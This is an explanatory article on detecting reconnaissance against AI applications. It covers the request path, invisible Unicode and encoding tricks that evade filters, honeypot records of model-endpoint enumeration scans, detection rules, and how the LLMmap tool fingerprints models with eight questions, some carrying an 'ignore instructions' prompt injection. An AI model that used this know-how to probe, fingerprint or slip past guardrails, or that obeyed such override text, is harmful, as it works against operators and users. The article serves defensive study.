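# Detecting reconnaissance, model fingerprinting and hidden-character evasion against AI applications

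## How an AI application reads text and what an attacker wants to learn about it

An AI application is a product that passes its users' text to a language model together with the operator's own instructions, data, filters and tools. Examples include customer-service chatbots and assistants that search a company's documents or answer its email. People who want to attack or misuse such a product often probe it first to learn how it works. Security practitioners call this stage reconnaissance, a term from conventional network testing. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) gives a classic example from that field, in which an attacker identifies a remote machine's operating system from how it behaves on the network. Fingerprinting an AI application similarly means identifying its language model from how the application behaves.

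Other techniques use characters that text can contain but a screen never displays. An attacker can use them to make the person who reads a message, the filter that checks it and the model that answers it each work from a different version. Where a defender could notice either kind of activity depends on the route that text takes through the application.

### The path of a request

When a user types "Weather in Paris?" into an assistant that can look up forecasts, the question goes to an endpoint, the network address where the application accepts requests from web pages or other programs. The first component to handle it is often an input guardrail, a filter or classifier that decides whether the text may go any further. As *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains, if the guardrail labels the input unsafe, the application returns a refusal and the model never receives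 the question.

The application then combines a question that passes with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and often with retrieved documents relevant to the question. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes the resulting "context window" as a short-term working memory that gathers user input, system messages and the output of other components. All of it reaches the model as a single input. Cisco, the network equipment maker, gives the example of a translation program in which the operator's one-line instruction, "Translate the following text from English to French:", is followed on the next line by the user's text. If a user writes an instruction there instead of a sentence to translate, the model may obey it. This is called prompt injection, and the instruction can also come from a retrieved document. Current chat models receive markers that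 label the source of each piece of text, but they have only learned to respect those markers, and nothing forces them to.

The tokeniser cuts this combined text into units and gives each unit a number. From the numbers the model produces an answer, one unit at a time, with some chance involved in each choice. Pasquini and colleagues write the whole arrangement, as an outsider meets it, in one line:

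O(q) = o, where o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

Here q is the user's query, o the output and v the version of the model. The letter s stands for the operator's configuration: the sampling settings, the system prompt, and any retrieval or step-by-step reasoning framework. The sign ~ means that the output is partly random, so the same q can produce a different o each time. The outsider picks q and reads o. Fingerprinting is the attempt to identify v from a few such pairs without knowing s.

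The model has no forecast for Paris in its memory, so it calls a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own activity, uses this request as an example in its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. The model calls a function named get_weather with the location Paris, the function returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model turns that into a sentence. An output guardrail may then check the sentence before the user gets it. According to Yang and colleagues, applications filter output because the input guardrail and the model can both treat a crafted input as safe when it leads to a harmful answer.

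| Step | What an outsider can observe | What the operator can record |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | Their own text, as sent | The text, the account, the network address, the time |
| Input guardrail | At most a refusal | The verdict and the text behind it |
| System prompt and retrieved documents | Nothing directly; traces in the answer | The full combined input |
| Tokeniser | Usually nothing | The number of tokens |
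| Model | The answer, after any filtering | The model's name and its unfiltered answer |
| Tools | Results that reach the answer, or effects elsewhere, such as an email | Each call, its arguments and its result |
| Output guardrail | At most a refusal | The verdict and the withheld answer |
| Log | Nothing | Whatever the operator has switched on |

A refusal can come from the input guardrail, the output guardrail or the model's own safety training, and these may look the same from outside. An operator who records each verdict can tell immediately which one refused, but an attacker has to work it out. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a later fingerprinting paper, assumes much the same kind of outsider, who can send queries and read responses but can't see the model's internals, and who may face filters on both input and output.

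The operator's advantage often shrinks in the last row of the table. In OpenTelemetry's format, the fields for the system instructions and the model's messages are opt-in. An older edition, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, has separate fields for the response identifier, the name of the model that answered and the number of tokens in and out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any software that can capture prompts and answers to let the operator turn capture off, partly for privacy, since users type personal information into these products. An operator may well have the token counts but not the text. Such a log can show that one account sent forty short requests in a minute, but not that all forty were about the system prompt. Even a log with the full text is of limited help if the analyst's screen doesn't show invisible characters.

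### What reconnaissance is after

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, separates reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information to plan an attack, from discovery, in which they explore a system after getting in. The distinction is less clear for a public chatbot because anyone who can type into it already has some access, so "reconnaissance" can refer to both.

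An attacker's most basic goal is to find a reachable endpoint. Attackers scan networks for open ports that suggest AI software, look for public chat agents, or, in one of MITRE's examples, email an organisation's service addresses and study the replies for signs that an AI agent is managing the inbox. Every later step targets the endpoint, but access to it can also be worth money. MITRE describes commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models, some of it from accounts that attackers have hijacked. The owners of those accounts are billed for the buyers' use. These services also mix traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse harder to detect.

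Next, the attacker wants to learn which model the application uses, and which version. Attacks tailored to a particular model tend to work better than generic ones, and some weaknesses exist only in certain versions. But according to Pasquini and colleagues, the larger benefit is that the attacker can prepare the attack outside the application. If the application runs an open model, the attacker can download a copy and search for effective inputs with full access to the model's internals. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can rehearse against the model maker's own service, which usually has looser request limits. Either way, the application receives far fewer suspicious requests, and the few probes that identify the model may be the only part of the preparation that a defender can find in its log.

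How useful a system prompt is to an attacker depends on what the operator put in it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Other prompts may reveal which requests the model should refuse, which user roles exist, what kind of database a tool uses, or even passwords. OWASP argues that nobody should treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. If reading the daily limit lets an attacker exceed it, the bank's mistake was relying on a language model to enforce it. This seems right, but even a prompt without sensitive details can be useful to an attacker. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* points out that a prompt can be part of a company's competitive advantage, and it also helps an attacker write instructions that fit the application. OWASP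 adds that attackers can infer many of the rules by using the product and watching what happens, a slower method that a detector will miss if it only looks for direct requests for the system prompt.

An AI application's tools determine what a successful prompt injection can do. If an assistant can only chat, an injection may make it say something embarrassing, but if it can also read a company's shared files and send email, an attacker could use it to steal those files. MITRE notes that a list of tools helps attackers choose the agents most worth attacking. Attackers may also look for events that trigger an agent, such as an incoming message, because these let them reach it from outside. A question as simple as "What tools do you have access to?" can reveal the tools, and a new user might ask the same thing.

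Attackers also want to identify guardrails, for the same reason they want to identify models. Many operators use or adapt open guardrails, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. Attackers who know which guardrail an application uses can run their own copy and test inputs against it without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

MITRE grades how well established each technique is, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized". It grades active scanning as "realized", discovering a system prompt or a list of tools as "demonstrated", and discovering a model's family as "feasible". Concern about fingerprinting therefore relies more on research than concern about scans does.

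### One string, four versions

Nearly all software represents text using Unicode, a standard that assigns each character a number called its code point, from U+0000 to U+10FFFF. The *Unicode Security Guide* gives the example of U+0041, the Latin capital A. Software stores or sends a code point as one or more bytes, most often using UTF-8. To display a code point, software renders it by looking up its shape in a font and drawing it, but some code points have no shape.

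Consider the word "cat" with a zero-width space, an invisible character, between the second and third letters:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+0063 | U+0061 | U+200B | U+0074 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 63 | 61 | E2 80 8B | 74 |
| On most screens | c | a | | t |

A person sees "cat", but a filter that searches for those three letters in a row finds no match, because the stored text has a fourth code point, an invisible character, between two of the letters. If the filter first deletes invisible characters, a simple case of normalisation, it finds the word. But the model still receives the original text unless the application passes on the cleaned copy.

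The model receives something different again. A tokeniser will typically have a single unit for a common word like "cat". With the extra character inside, it has to split the string, perhaps into "ca", something for the invisible character, and "t". Whether the model then responds as if it had received "cat" depends on its training and can't be determined from the string. Cisco relays one explanation of why models can follow text written entirely in invisible tag characters, which is that the tokeniser splits each character into a marker and the ordinary letter it mirrors, and the model in effect ignores the markers. This is plausible because all the characters in that block begin with the same two bytes, F3 A0. However, Cisco doesn't report a test of it, and tokenisers differ.

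The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) puts the general problem simply: a machine has no difficulty distinguishing two different sequences of characters, while a person may find it very hard. Five classes of character cause most of the trouble:

- Tag characters are invisible code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F, most of which mirror ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation).
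- Zero-width characters, such as the zero-width space U+200B and the joiners U+200C and U+200D, take up no room on the line but can separate or connect the letters around them.
- Variation selectors follow another character and choose which of its forms the screen draws, for instance the plain or the coloured version of a symbol.
- Direction controls set whether text runs left to right or right to left, and some of them, as UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* explains, reverse the order in which text appears.
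- Look-alike letters come from different alphabets but have the same shape, like the Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430), a pair from *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

Encodings disguise text while leaving every character visible. Base64, a common way to write data as plain letters and digits, turns "cat" into "Y2F0". A person can't read the result and a filter for "cat" won't match it, but a capable model may decode it.

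All of these characters have legitimate uses. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, adding a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to a Persian word changes its meaning from "names of" to "a letter". A detector that flags every such character will also flag ordinary Persian text.

### How to measure a detector

The detection rate is the share of real attacks or probes that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

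Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is the measure analysts notice most in their work, and it depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are probes. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 probes but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so an analyst opens roughly twelve alerts to find one probe. In a test with 1,000 probes and 1,000 harmless requests, the same detector flags 900 probes and 10 harmless requests, which gives a precision of almost 99%.

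This matters a great deal for reconnaissance because many probes are questions that curious customers also ask. An operator can calculate precision on live traffic by investigating alerts. The detection rate is harder to calculate because it also depends on attacks that raised no alert, so the operator needs a set of known attacks to test against.

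## A scan of exposed model endpoints recorded by honeypots in 2025 and 2026

A honeypot is a decoy server that records everything sent to it. Because it has no real users, almost everything it receives is a scan or an attack. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet-wide scanning, ran honeypots posing as Ollama, a popular program for hosting language models on one's own computers. The honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and GreyNoise identified two campaigns among them.

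### Callbacks and model names

The smaller campaign tested for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server contact an address the outsider chooses. The attackers used Ollama's ability to download models from an online registry, sending download requests that pointed to addresses they were watching. If a server contacted one of those addresses, it had the flaw. GreyNoise counted 1,688 of these sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. It thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws) probably sent them, but it suspected from the scale and holiday timing that some were pushing the limits of legitimate research. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* later confirmed the campaign from a separate set of sensors. Operators can counter it by restricting the registries Ollama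 may use and blocking unexpected outgoing connections.

The larger campaign began on 28 December 2025 and came from two IP addresses. In eleven days, 45.88.186.70 produced 49,955 sessions and 204.76.203.125 produced 30,514. The total of 80,469 was 88% of all sessions the honeypots recorded over the whole period. The campaign used enumeration, trying the names of more than 73 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI to see which ones got a response. GreyNoise calls these "model endpoints", although a single network address can offer many models.

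According to GreyNoise, the scanner was looking for misconfigured proxies. Many companies place a proxy between their software and the commercial model providers. The proxy holds the company's paid API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer to a provider, and forwards each request to the model it names. If the proxy doesn't check who sent a request, a stranger can use the company's keys without seeing them.

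The scanner tried OpenAI's request format, which many other programs also accept, and Google Gemini's. OpenAI's format puts the model's name in the body of the request, while Gemini's puts it in the web address. An ordinary web server log records the address but not the body, so an operator with only that log would see only the model names sent in Gemini's format.

### What a harmless question can reveal

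None of the prompts contained an attack. GreyNoise believes the scanner kept them bland so that it could find out which model answered without setting off security alerts. It published five of them with their counts:

| Prompt | Occurrences | What the response could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 | Whether the named model answers at all |
| "How many states are there in the United States?" | 27,778 | Whether a working language model wrote the reply, and something of its style |
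| The states question, then "What is todays date? What model are you?" | 17,979 | Also whether the application supplies the date, and what the model calls itself |
| (empty) | 8,073 | How the server handles missing input; an error message may name its software |
| "How many letter r are in the word strawberry?" | 2,024 | Whether the model is too weak or too old to answer correctly |

A question with a known answer helps check that a model is present, because a web server can report success and return a page without one. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that early models in particular had trouble with the states question, and that the way a model handles it helps tell one from another. A single question can only be a rough guide, and researchers who identify models with trained classifiers use several questions chosen for the purpose.

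A language model has no clock, so if it gives the correct date, the application has probably supplied it. The name a model gives for itself is less reliable, since a system prompt can assign it any name and models sometimes give the wrong one. Still, if a request specifies an expensive model and the response gives a different name, the server may be substituting a cheaper model.

Models were once known for getting the strawberry question wrong because they receive words as units rather than letters. The newsletter essay *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* interprets the question as a test of whether a model is close to the state of the art and therefore worth stealing. Leading models could already answer it by the time of this scan, so a right answer was less informative than a wrong one.

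The five counts add up to 88,570, which is 8,101 more than the campaign's 80,469 sessions. GreyNoise's summary doesn't explain the difference, but the simplest explanation is that some sessions contained more than one prompt. Without the empty prompts, the total is 80,497, only 28 more than the number of sessions, so the honeypots may have recorded an empty prompt alongside a real one in roughly 8,000 sessions. This is a guess based only on the numbers. The counts are safer to use as proportions than as exact totals.

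### Why an ordinary rate limit may miss the scan

Over the eleven days, or 15,840 minutes, the busier address averaged about 3.2 sessions a minute (49,955 ÷ 15,840) and the other about 1.9. A person chatting quickly might send three messages a minute. A rate limit caps the number of requests a client can make in a given period. If an operator allowed 60 a minute, which would not be unusual for an endpoint that other programs call, the busier address could have sent nineteen times as much traffic before reaching the cap. The averages also cover all of GreyNoise's honeypots together, so if there were several, each received less.

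An average can hide bursts, however. If the busier address had sent each day's sessions in a single hour, it would have sent about 76 a minute and exceeded the cap. GreyNoise advises operators to watch for "rapid-fire requests" to several models, which suggests that at least some of the traffic arrived quickly, but its summary gives no hourly figures.

How well a rate limit works also depends on what the operator counts. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, ran honeypots from February to June 2026 and recorded one client that sent about 23,000 requests for 31 models while rotating through 40 API keys, an average of about 575 requests per key. A per-key limit would have counted this client as 40 separate clients with fairly modest traffic, so operators need to count requests by address as well.

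### Detection rules from the traffic

The number of different models a client requests is a better sign of scanning than its request rate. People using a finished AI application never name a model, because the application does that for them. A program that calls a proxy usually requests the same one or two models all day. A client that requests more than seventy stands out even if it sends those requests slowly.

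The rule needs to count distinct model names over a long enough window. At 3.2 requests a minute, a scanner that sent everything to one server would get through 73 names in about 23 minutes. If it divided the same traffic evenly among fifty servers, each would receive a request roughly every 16 minutes, and the full list would take about 19 hours. Counting distinct names over a day would catch both scans, but counting over five minutes could miss the slower one. Splunk's published detection rule, *Ollama Possible API Endpoint Scan Reconnaissance*, detects a client that tries several of Ollama's web addresses in a short time. It helps against some scans, but wouldn't match a scanner that sends every request to one address and changes only the model name.

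Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* recommends a stricter rule that flags any request for a model the operator doesn't host, such as a request for Grok on a server that offers only Llama. Both rules need the model's name and some way to identify the client, but not the user's text, so they work even when an operator has turned off prompt logging for privacy. Both rules also need the log to include requests that the server rejected.

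False alarms will come from developers comparing models, monitoring programs that check each model in turn, and old software that still requests retired models. The operator can exempt known clients like these. An attacker can stay under the threshold by spreading the model names over many addresses, or by reading the server's catalogue first and requesting only models that exist.

Model servers usually have an endpoint that lists their models, such as /api/tags in Ollama or /v1/models in servers that follow OpenAI's format. Zenity Labs recorded about 31,000 requests for these lists from about 1,000 IP addresses. Legitimate chat programs also request the lists to fill their menus, so alerting on every request would produce many false alarms. Requests without a valid API key are more suspicious.

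Matching the stock questions is the easiest rule to write. The missing apostrophe in "todays" makes that prompt a very specific string to search for, at least until someone corrects it. But "hi" and the empty prompt make up 46% of the prompts GreyNoise counted, and neither is enough for an alert by itself, because real users type "hi" too. The questions are also easy to reword and date quickly. The states question isn't among the prompts Zenity Labs lists from its later honeypots, where greetings and words like "ping" were common. Only 446 requests there asked a model to identify itself, compared with roughly 60,000 simple checks that a server was working and the 31,000 catalogue reads, so an alert on identity questions would have caught about half a percent of this traffic. Alerts based on prompt content can't catch catalogue reads, since those contain no prompt.

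A stock question is stronger evidence of scanning when it appears with other signs. A client that asks one model about strawberries is probably a curious person, but a client that sends identical text to twelve models is almost certainly a program, although it might be a developer's test program.

Client fingerprints describe how a program communicates rather than the content of its requests. The JA4 methods produce short codes from technical details of a connection, and one of them, JA4H, summarises how a client arranges its web requests. In the callback campaign, GreyNoise found a single JA4H code in 99% of the attacks, even though they came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. The code therefore covered far more of the traffic than blocking any one address would have. However, GreyNoise assigns it only to the callback campaign, so operators shouldn't expect blocking it to stop the enumeration.

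The code also identifies a tool, not its user. GreyNoise thinks the tool was probably Nuclei, an open-source scanner that an operator's own security testers may use. Two other codes GreyNoise published describe connection settings typical of a certain Linux setup and of VPNs or tunnels, which many harmless visitors share. An attacker can change a fingerprint by changing software or settings. If an application sits behind a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic, the fingerprints of the underlying connection may describe the load balancer instead of the visitor.

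Placeholder keys are a rarer but cleaner signal. Documentation often includes a sample key, and some operators never replace it. The client with 40 keys tried "sk-1234", a default for LiteLLM, a widely used proxy program. *Scanning for exposed Anthropic Models* (Ullrich, 2026) reports a scanner that used the key "password". An alert on keys like these will sometimes catch a developer who copied an example without editing it, which the operator would probably also want to know. It won't catch attackers who use stolen keys.

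### Who was scanning, and what for

GreyNoise concludes from the history of the two addresses that a professional threat actor ran the enumeration. Its sensors had recorded the addresses more than four million times in total, and both had tried to exploit known software flaws, over 200 in all. GreyNoise infers that the actor was using the scan to build a list of targets for later attacks.

The history of the two addresses justifies blocking them, but it is weaker evidence of who was using them. Both belong to hosting companies, and several customers can use the same address, at once or one after another. The people who targeted the flaws may not be the people who ran the model scan.

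Didier Stevens, a volunteer analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports from sensors around the world, interpreted similar traffic differently. In *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026), he described finding many requests with that same question in honeypot logs. He thought the senders were looking for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Rudis, whose company had reached the more alarming conclusion, told IT Brew that an index of available models would also be valuable to brokers who sell access.

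The most specific evidence for resale concerns GreyNoise's second address, 204.76.203.125. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) connect it to silver.inc, a marketplace that they say resold access to more than 30 model providers without permission, at discounts of 40 to 60%. They work for Pillar Security, an AI security company whose honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days. In their account, the marketplace's infrastructure tested servers on average two to eight hours after public scanning had reached them. It tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and assessed the quality of their answers.

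This fits GreyNoise's data well. A reseller needs to know which paid models a proxy can reach and whether those models are genuine, and the five prompts would help with both. But the overview gives more evidence about who runs silver.inc than about its connection to this address. It does place the marketplace in the same block of 256 addresses, and advises operators to block all of them. In February 2026 Ullrich found another address in that block, 204.76.203.210, scanning for Anthropic models, and noted that it was a known exit node for Tor, an anonymity network. Anyone using Tor can send traffic through an exit node, so sharing a block of addresses is weak evidence of who sent a request.

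Resale seems the most likely purpose of the traffic from the second address, though not by a wide margin. For the first address, the only evidence of purpose is GreyNoise's inference from the address's history. Both explanations could be true, since a reseller can be professional and a list of open servers can be sold more than once.

Later honeypots provide more evidence of unauthorised use. In *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026), Johannes Ullrich describes a colleague's honeypot that claimed to offer a few modest models. After scanners found it, other clients connected and asked for models it had never listed. Ullrich suggests that whoever found the server had advertised it to customers as something much better. The customers are also at risk, because a stranger's server can send back harmful commands for their software to execute.

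Some of those who take free computing power use it to attack others. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three operators who connected their own AI agents to its decoys. One sent a 140,000-character prompt that set up a penetration-testing agent, a program that looks for ways into computer systems, and directed it at a real French auction site. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools. Such operators typically begin with a short "hello" to check that the server answers, and serious abuse can start with the next request. The abuse is fairly easy to recognise if whoever runs the server records request bodies, because the client has to resend the agent's instructions and tool definitions with every request. Sysdig, a cloud security company, captured another attack framework in much the same way on a model server it could monitor.

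Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* further supports GreyNoise's reading. Wiz, also a cloud security company, ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building AI agents. On LiteLLM servers with the default key, attackers asked the model to reply with only its name. In the same sessions, they searched for configuration files and tried to extract the proxy's master key from memory. Wiz thinks the model's answer helped attackers decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's quota or leave. Other attackers requested LiteLLM's list of models by exploiting a flaw that made it accept any key, even a single letter. Wiz also saw attackers use flaws in AI software to install programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

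An operator who finds an enumeration scan in the logs can't tell from the prompts which of these plans the scanner had. If the server answered, the operator should check the bill for unauthorized use and the machine for signs of a break-in. Requiring a real key from every client prevents the simplest forms of free use and resale, though the LiteLLM flaw shows that the key check can fail.

### What decoys leave out

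A honeypot can't provide a false positive rate because it has no legitimate users to flag by mistake. A rule that catches all 80,469 sessions might still overwhelm an analyst with false alarms at a company where hundreds of developers compare models every day. GreyNoise and Zenity Labs publish signals to watch for but don't report how often those signals appear in normal business traffic. An operator can measure this by running the rules over a month of old logs and investigating what they flag.

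The decoys in these studies imitate model servers, proxies and developer tools. A customer-service chatbot, by contrast, usually has a text box, a login or at least a web session, and no field for choosing a model. An attacker has to identify the model by asking questions through the text box, so counting the model names requested won't help the defender. The honeypot results therefore apply most directly to companies that host their own models or proxies, including forgotten test deployments.

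These records also count attempts, so they are weak evidence of how many real servers gave strangers access. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's decoy that handled more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 26,000 of them (23%) tried to discover AI capabilities or exploit models and agents. In the final week, the researcher counted 175 active attempts to hijack the model. If AI-related traffic was steady at around 6,000 requests a week, those attempts made up about 3% of that week's AI-related requests.

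Honeypot records may miss careful attackers altogether. *SoK* (2025), a survey of existing research on honeypots and language models, finds that a reasonably intelligent adversary can still recognise honeypots, including those that use a language model to seem more realistic. An attacker who recognises a decoy can leave before revealing anything, and one who has chosen a particular company has no reason to visit a decoy at all. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains that spreading sensors over several cloud providers and regions helps separate internet-wide scans from targeted activity. A company can compare its own logs with such data, since a probe that also reached decoys across providers and regions was probably not aimed at that company.

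*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) covers 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no AI software but still received roughly 200 AI-related requests. Some were for lists of models, and others were attempts to start a session in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects models to tools and data. The MCP requests came from 49 addresses, more than any other kind of scan in the logs. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes a much narrower scan, in which one address made 52 requests over about five weeks for files where AI tools keep their settings and passwords.

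On a server like Santander Pelaez's, a request for a list of models has almost no innocent explanation, so a simple search of the web log for that request works as a detector with hardly any false alarms. Once the company starts running a model there, its own software will send that request too.

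## How LLMmap identifies a model from eight questions

The scanner in GreyNoise's honeypot logs asked models what they were, but models often answer that question wrongly. LLMmap is a research tool that identifies models more reliably. It sends an application eight fixed questions, passes the answers to a small classifier trained on the answers of known models, and returns the most likely model and version. Pasquini and colleagues published a preprint about it in 2024 and presented the final paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They named the tool after Nmap, a program that security testers use to identify machines on a network, and released its code so that operators could test their own applications.

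### What makes a question useful

The attacker can't see the system prompt and other settings, which Pasquini and colleagues call the "prompting configuration" and write as s, so a good question has to meet two conditions.

The first condition is that different models give different answers:

q* = argmax_q E_(v,v') [ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v'(q) ) ]

Here v and v' are two model versions, d is the distance between their answers, and E is the average over all pairs of versions. The best question q* is the one with the largest average distance.

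The second is that one model gives much the same answer in every application:

q* = argmin_q E_(s,s') [ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s'(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

Now the version v stays fixed while s and s' are two prompting configurations, and the best question has the smallest average distance.

The attacker needs a question that different models answer differently, but that each model answers consistently even when the system prompt changes. Nearly every model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with 4, so the answer doesn't help identify the model. A request for a poem gets different poems from different models, but the same model also writes a different poem on each attempt.

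The researchers selected questions by testing them, not by calculating the formulas that describe the goal. They collected about 50 candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and built the set one question at a time. At each step, they trained a classifier with each remaining candidate added to the set and kept the one that improved accuracy most. Choosing eight questions from 50 this way takes 372 training runs (50 + 49 + ... + 43). The method can miss the best possible set because it never revisits an earlier choice, and the researchers don't claim to have found the best one.

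However, it favours questions that complement each other. For example, strings of random characters did poorly as the only question, but the researchers found that such weak questions can improve a set by separating a few models that the stronger questions fail to distinguish.

### The eight questions

The final set contains five types of question:

| Type | What the tool asks | What an operator might notice |
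|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who created the model; which model it is | A phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions |
| Facts about the model | The size of its training dataset; the date its data ends | Very little, since curious users ask the same things |
| Harmful request | How to build a bomb | A refusal |
| Settled but controversial topics | Whether climate change is a pressing issue; whether 9/11 was real | A topic unrelated to most products, and in the second question another phrase about ignoring instructions |
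| Mixed languages | A greeting in French, English and Spanish | An odd message, though some real customers write this way |

A question about the size of a model's training dataset often gets a made-up answer. The answer still helps the attacker identify the model, because it tends to differ between versions.

Safety training makes a model refuse the harmful request regardless of its system prompt, so the refusal is stable across applications. The wording of the refusal helps identify the model because it differs between models. Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, tends to repeat the harmful task in its refusal, while GPT-4o doesn't. Questions about climate change or 9/11 also draw on safety training, but they produce longer answers that reveal more of the model's style.

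Three of the eight questions include a simple prompt injection, surrounded by stray punctuation, that tells the model to disregard earlier instructions. The injection is meant to make the model answer without the role its system prompt assigned. In one example, adding it to a question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%. The researchers found that it made little difference to harmful requests, which models refuse in any role.

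The injections also make LLMmap easier to catch. *AdaptPrint* tested the eight questions against filters that operators can install. A prompt-injection detector from Meta flagged three of the eight, and a jailbreak detector from OpenAI flagged four. The three are probably the ones with injections, and the bomb question is an obvious candidate for the fourth. A filter for off-topic questions did much better, flagging 133 of 144 questions (92%) across 18 assistants with different jobs. These figures cover only probes, so they don't measure how many ordinary customers the same filters would turn away.

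An operator who logs users' text could also search for the published questions. Asking for the data cutoff date is not suspicious by itself, but an account that does so, sends a greeting in three languages and then brings up 9/11 is almost certainly running LLMmap. This search takes little effort and should cause very few false alarms, but it only catches people who use the tool unchanged. A rate limit won't help, since eight messages is an ordinary length for a conversation.

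### Why a model's own answer is unreliable

Two of the eight questions ask the model to identify itself. The equivalent in network testing is banner grabbing, where a tester connects to a server and reads the name and version it sends back. Server software usually sends its real name unless someone has changed it. A language model generates its name as it does any other text, and Pasquini and colleagues found several reasons not to trust the answer.

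Most of the models tested didn't give their name. Those that did usually gave only the family, such as Llama or Phi, without the size or version an attacker needs. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, correctly identified its exact version. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt with a single line.

Many models gave a wrong name without any such instruction. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, Upstage's SOLAR said it was GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. This usually happens when a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, most often one of OpenAI's. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also attributes the confusion to training data that mentions popular services and other models. In *STEMMA* (2026), models still gave wrong answers in conversations designed to undermine their claims about who made them, mostly naming Anthropic, OpenAI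 or Google.

A consistently wrong answer can still help to identify a model, because a classifier can learn which models give it. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi, so the error separates two models from the same family. Google's Gemma models declined to answer, in wording that no other model used. "Who created you?" was the most reliable question of this type because system prompts affected its answers less than the answers to "What's your name?".

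### From eight answers to a name

LLMmap first runs each question and each answer through an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers. LLMmap then joins the question and answer vectors and compresses them into a single vector of 384 numbers for each exchange. An attacker may reword the standard questions to avoid a blocklist, and including the question in the vector helps the classifier handle the new wording.

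A small transformer, the kind of network that language models are built on, then processes the eight vectors together, because what one answer reveals can depend on the others. For example, an answer that names OpenAI as the model's creator could come from one of OpenAI's own models or from one of the many imitators, and the wording of the model's refusal may show which. The order of the questions makes no difference. Excluding the ready-made embedding model, the classifier has about 8 million adjustable values and takes up 30 megabytes, so an attacker can run it on an ordinary computer.

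LLMmap comes in two forms. The closed-set form assumes that the application runs one of the 42 model versions the classifier learned during training. Its final layer scores each version, and LLMmap returns the one with the highest score. If the application runs any other model, the closed-set form misidentifies it as one of the 42.

Open-set identification can handle models that came out after the classifier's training. Instead of a name, the network produces a signature of 384 numbers. During training, the researchers showed it pairs of answer sets. If both sets came from the same model in different configurations, the network learned to give them similar signatures, and if they came from different models, it learned to push the signatures apart. To identify an application, LLMmap compares its signature a with each stored signature b using cosine similarity:

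cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and gets smaller as they diverge. LLMmap picks the model with the highest value. A new model can be added to the database without retraining the network. Someone asks it the eight questions, preferably under several system prompts, and stores the average signature. *KBF* (2026) added 16 newer models this way, then checked whether services that claimed to sell access to a particular model matched it.

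LLMmap always finds a nearest signature, even when the right one is missing from the database. The researchers tried to detect such cases by setting a maximum distance, but typical distances varied too much between models. A second classifier, which uses the distribution of distances to all the stored signatures, worked better. On ten new models, it was right about whether the database contained the correct signature 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

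### The test on 42 models

The researchers tested LLMmap on 36 popular open models and six proprietary ones, three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They simulated applications by combining each model with random sampling settings, one of 60 system prompts, and sometimes a template for retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. They trained the classifier on 75 configurations of each model, or 3,150 sets of answers in total.

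The researchers never tested the classifier on a system prompt or template it had seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by remembering how a model behaves as, say, a library assistant. However, four out of five entries in the template pool were blank, so the results mostly describe simple chatbots. The results also come entirely from simulations, since the researchers chose not to probe other people's applications.

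| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closed-set, eight questions | 95.3% |
| Closed-set, first three questions | About 90% |
| Open-set, model included in training | 91% |
| Open-set, model left out of training and added to the database later | 81.2% |
| Open-set, ten further models | 81.7% |

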